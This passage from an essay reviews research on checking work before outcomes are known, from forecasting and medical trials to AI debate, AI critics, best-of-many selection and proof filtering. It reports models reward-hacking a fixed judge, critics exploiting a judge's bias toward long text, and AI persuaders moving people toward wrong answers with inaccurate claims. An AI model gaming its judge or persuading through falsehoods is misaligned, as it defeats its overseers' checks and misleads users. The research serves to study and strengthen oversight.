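Everyone's forecasts were worse at longer range, but errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years, compared with 52% from other forecasters, and raised fewer false alarms. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any range.

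Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind bomb-making is much better defined than the science of why borders move. That fits Kahneman and Klein's first condition but fits the second less well, because the nuclear specialists can hardly have had much feedback on 25-year forecasts. They seem to have reasoned from their knowledge of which countries had active weapons programmes and serious enemies.

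The evidence is thin because only fifteen nuclear specialists took part, they worked quickly, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. A sceptic could say that one group's preconceptions happened to suit one period of history. The specialists still led when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the hard cases, but many of those judgements concerned the same few countries.

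Even 25 years of waiting may give little evidence about which forecast of a rare event is right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of nuclear war at 5% a year and another at 0.1%. The chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is 28% (0.95²⁵) if the first is right and 98% (0.999²⁵) if the second is. Going 25 years without one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second forecaster by only about 3.5.

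Argument doesn't necessarily settle who is right before the outcome is known. For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity's survival for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

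### Deciding before the results are in

People usually can't wait 25 years before using a piece of work, but they can look for an early indicator, a quick result that tends to go with the slow one. Heart attack patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in a trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. *The reversal of cardiology practices* treats this trial as the moment when it became clear that randomised trials could overturn current practice.

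The doctors had measured the indicator correctly, but hadn't verified that improving it would save lives. Similarly, delivering chemotherapy directly to the liver shrank more tumours than giving it through a vein, but in one trial median survival was 14.7 months with the first method and 14.8 with the second. Some early indicators do predict the final result. Tetlock's nuclear specialists, for example, were already slightly ahead after five years and stayed ahead. But we can know which indicators to trust only if someone has waited for the final results in earlier cases.

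A method can also be tested on past cases whose outcomes are already known, which takes days instead of decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper forward-looking experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. But old forecasts are often too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that the data needed to check a precise one may be hard to find or no longer reliable. People who design a method today also know how history turned out, and can unintentionally fit the method to it. Even if they avoid this, the method may fail on future cases that don't resemble past ones.

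Taking reversible steps limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't detect it. A hospital can give a new drug to a few patients and stop if they get worse. Mathematicians did something similar when they stopped relying on Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem without knowing which side was right. They were lucky with the false lemma, because other work already depended on it and the weaker version happened to be enough. A small trial reveals little about harms that are rare or that appear after the step can no longer be reversed. Reversibility also helps only if somebody is looking for harm, as with the stockings, which doctors could have taken off at any time.

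Long-lasting liability gives producers a reason to be careful about faults that buyers can't see. In France, builders are liable for serious structural defects for ten years after the owner accepts the building, and they must insure against such claims. A beam that gives way after thirty years falls outside that period. Extending the liability to thirty years would help only partly, because the builder may have gone out of business by then. Even a builder who expects to survive may care little about a claim so far in the future. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a €1 million claim in thirty years is worth about €231,000 today. An insurer that expects to pay the claim has reason to send an inspector, who must judge the beam while it still looks sound.

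## Experiments in which weaker judges get help

An inspector who can't wait thirty years to see whether a beam fails might judge it better with help, such as an AI system that points out possible faults. Researchers test whether such help works by using questions whose answers they already know. They give these questions to people or weaker AI models that lack the knowledge or skill to answer them on their own, provide the help, and count how often these judges reach the right answer.

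Researchers need a baseline for the score, because the judges might have done as well alone or by agreeing with whatever the AI system told them. Many experiments therefore include *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

### Debates judged by non-experts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people with no expertise in the topics they judged, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose which of two statements was true. Some then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.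 Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead questioned a single consultant.

The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges in each began with a false belief about the topic. Guessing would have given 50%, so debate took its judges from worse than guessing to slightly better. There were only about 90 of them, too few to be sure that their final score was better than chance. Pooling several judges' votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

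An earlier experiment had much better results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) asked people about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Judges chose correctly between two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

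These judges had the skill they needed and lacked only the text. Once a debater had shown them the right passage, they could understand it as well as anyone, and the software stopped debaters from inventing evidence. By contrast, someone who doesn't know organic chemistry can't catch up by reading one genuine quotation.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks. Carro and colleagues report that when no information was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge for the answer.

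Elasky and colleagues looked for the reason with five pairs of AI models, using programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a second copy of it endorsed or criticised the answer, and the weaker model judged. Adding the critic helped with three pairs, whose judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and made no difference with the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where it didn't help, judges tended to treat an objection as one more opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions make sense, since a critic that knows no more than the judge has little to offer.

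AI judges also had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Assistants that are sometimes wrong

A simpler kind of help is a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained AI models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, the result Leike cited as early evidence for his plan. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading. The judges had the original text, so they could check each criticism themselves.

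Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But they found no clear sign that the models' critiques were catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones, so a model may detect that something is wrong and still fail to point it out.

In another 2022 experiment, by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an unreliable AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy involves no checking, and it beats the model only as long as people know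 some answers that the model gets wrong.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions that a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no difference overall, though it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people searched the web to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

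Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a stronger assistant, GPT-5-mini, and tasks that included GPQA's hardest questions and spotting deception. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance.

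Across all the tasks, unassisted people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added about nine points to the model's score. The rule Xu and colleagues tried, based on how confident the people and the model were, added 0.4 points, largely because the model's confidence was about the same when it was wrong as when it was right.

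Help can also make checking worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with or without an AI assistant. When the assistant was wrong, those who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than those with no assistant. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study usually resisted wrong verdicts. Their training may have protected them, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

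### Is the true side more persuasive?

Debate works only if the side telling the truth has an advantage, and Khan and colleagues found that it does. When they chose more persuasive arguments for the debaters, the debaters became better at defending right answers relative to wrong ones, and the judges became more accurate. But when they did the same for consultants, the judges became less accurate.

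Other experiments with a single adviser also give little reason to expect the true side to win. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which they had told to argue for a particular answer. In the last conversation, it always disagreed with the student's original choice. It persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students' accuracy on these questions went from 51% to 47% after the conversation. Across the whole series of experiments, the true side had an advantage only when people were already very confident.

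Jones and colleagues report that feedback made a large difference. People who learned the right answer after each conversation followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. People without feedback followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. People learned whom to trust after four or five questions with immediate answers, but the buyer of a credence good never gets those answers. Even students who had worked out that the adviser was often wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

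Better human opponents might not be enough to protect people from a persuasive AI system. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare arguments on British policy questions. In text conversations, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. After further coaching, the debaters could match an AI system only if it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

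The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation, compared with 12 under the speed and length limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Listeners' impression that a speaker had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that were false. Policy questions have no agreed correct answers, so Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't measure whether people ended up with wrong ones. But a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones is poorly placed to verify anything by listening.

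Several other results fit this pattern:

- In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than paid human persuaders at moving quiz takers towards right answers, and also towards wrong ones.
- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimates that 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions.
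- *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for the truth when AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them.

People in these studies heard from one side, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges heard two and could rely on the quotations. The true side's advantage probably depends on judges hearing an opposing debater who can point to evidence they can check.

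### Choosing the best of many candidates

A verifier may be able to ask for many pieces of work and keep the one that looks best. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much an imperfect judge gains this way. Let G be a candidate's true quality and P the judge's score, both measured on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If G and P together follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, then

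G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is the part of the quality that has nothing to do with the score. The judge picks the candidate with the highest P. Because Z is independent of P, the pick is no better or worse than average on Z, so that part contributes nothing. The expected quality of the pick is therefore

ρ × (the expected highest of N scores).

For a perfect judge, ρ is 1. An imperfect judge gains ρ times as much.

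Suppose a company receives 4,096 reports whose quality averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A perfect judge would pick one worth about 86 points. A judge with ρ = 0.5 would on average pick one worth about 68. When Reddy and Karmakar simulated this case, the imperfect judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain over the average report. A perfect judge could do as well choosing from about 18 reports, so the company would be paying for thousands of extra reports to make up for its judge's errors.

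The formula assumes that the judge's errors are random noise. If the judge has a particular blind spot, it may give its highest scores to candidates whose flaws it can't detect. Reddy and Karmakar trained a simple judge to score small computer programs by the instructions they contained, without running them. Its picks improved as the number of candidates grew to about 500. With 2,048 candidates, its picks scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.08 of a random program. A judge that ran the programs reached 0.83.

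The formula can also underestimate how well a judge will choose. Some AI judges' scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with whether programs worked, but the programs they picked from 32 candidates were still 74% as good as a perfect judge's picks. They were better at ranking the top candidates than the overall correlation suggested.

### Producers that learn from the verdicts

Training changes how a producer writes reports, unlike choosing among finished ones. A producer rewarded for approval learns to make more of whatever the judge approves, including the mistakes the judge misses. The correlation between score and quality therefore falls during training, so a value of ρ measured at the start overstates what the judge will achieve. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed judge, its reward climbed while its programs' score in real tests fell by 90%. Repeatedly updating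 the judge with some real test results kept that score six times higher than with the fixed judge.

Human judges have the same problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human approval encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers. Wentworth had this effect in mind when he used Goodhart's law to argue against Leike's plan.

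Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could stop a model from learning to convince a weaker judge of wrong answers. They first trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The judge approved a growing share of the solutions, but accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In a second version, they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, and rewarded it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

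The longer-lasting peak is more useful than the extra two points, because someone without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training. But the method needed careful adjustment. In early trials the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated error. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

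### Filtering proofs before an expert reads them

An unreliable verifier can still save time if an expert makes the final decision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, which filters proofs for expert review without a proof assistant. An AI model reads a proof as a whole and in parts, and lists possible errors. It then considers each one separately many times, deciding each time whether it is a real error that invalidates the proof. If enough of these verdicts confirm any one error, OSVerify rejects the proof.

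This relies on claimed errors being easier to confirm than to find, as one of Wentworth's commenters suggested about security flaws. Nie and colleagues tested the idea on research-level problems, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly separating right from wrong scores 1. The same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific claimed errors.

A filter that rejects more wrong proofs usually rejects more correct ones too. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on the share of correct proofs it may reject, and measured how many wrong ones it removed. For one of the two models they tested, the percentages were:

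| Problems | Method | No correct proofs lost | Up to 5% lost | Up to 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University competition | Repeated votes on the whole proof | 0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| University competition | OSVerify | 0 | 70.4 | 77.9 |
| University competition | OSVerify with extra training | 85.8 | 89.6 | 92.3 |
| Research level | Repeated votes on the whole proof | 29.5 | 35.9 | 48.8 |
| Research level | OSVerify | 50.4 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
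| Research level | OSVerify with extra training | 57.8 | 62.3 | 62.7 |

Averaged over three sets of problems at the 5% limit, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than voting did. With extra training, it left them with 57% fewer. Nie and colleagues used the same proofs to choose the cut-off for rejection and to measure the results, so results on new proofs would probably be somewhat worse.

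To see what this means for an expert, suppose a share p of the proofs are correct, and the filter rejects a share r of the wrong ones and a share f of the correct ones. For each correct proof that gets through, the expert has to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

proofs in total. If one research-level proof in a hundred is correct, that makes 100 proofs without a filter. At the 5% limit it falls to about 68 with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 with extra training. This more than halves the expert's work, but 39 of those 40 proofs are still wrong, so getting past the filter is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The wrong proofs also came from models that hadn't been practising against OSVerify, and a producer trained to get past it would be a harder test.

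With stronger models, OSVerify found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. OSVerify also helped an AI system prove three open conjectures connected with the Langlands programme, a network of links between number theory and other parts of mathematics, and experts checked those proofs too.

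### When AI models check better than they produce

An AI model is most useful as a verifier if it can recognise right answers that it couldn't have produced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested this in *The Future of Facts* by teaching eight models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. With further training on unrelated material, they lost the ability to state the fact sooner than the ability to confirm it.

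The advantage of checking reversed when a fact changed. After Davidson and colleagues replaced the old cure with a new one in the training material, the models named the new cure when asked for the cure, but confirmed either one as correct when asked about it. The material contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong. A model may therefore be good at checking facts it has rarely seen but bad at checking outdated ones. Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers also suggested that checking has an advantage mainly for facts that are neither very well covered nor almost absent in the training data.

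In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small models write several stories and pick their own best one. Creative writing has no answer key, so GPT-5.2 judged quality, and it preferred the picks to the models' ordinary stories. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the models judge stories better than they write them. But the test is easy to pass, because under the selection formula any judge whose scores correlate positively with quality will on average pick something better than a random draft.

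They also trained models on such judgements. With a fixed list of criteria, the models' scores rose steadily but the stories didn't consistently improve. Comparing stories in pairs and adding the criteria one at a time worked better, and human readers preferred the resulting model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.
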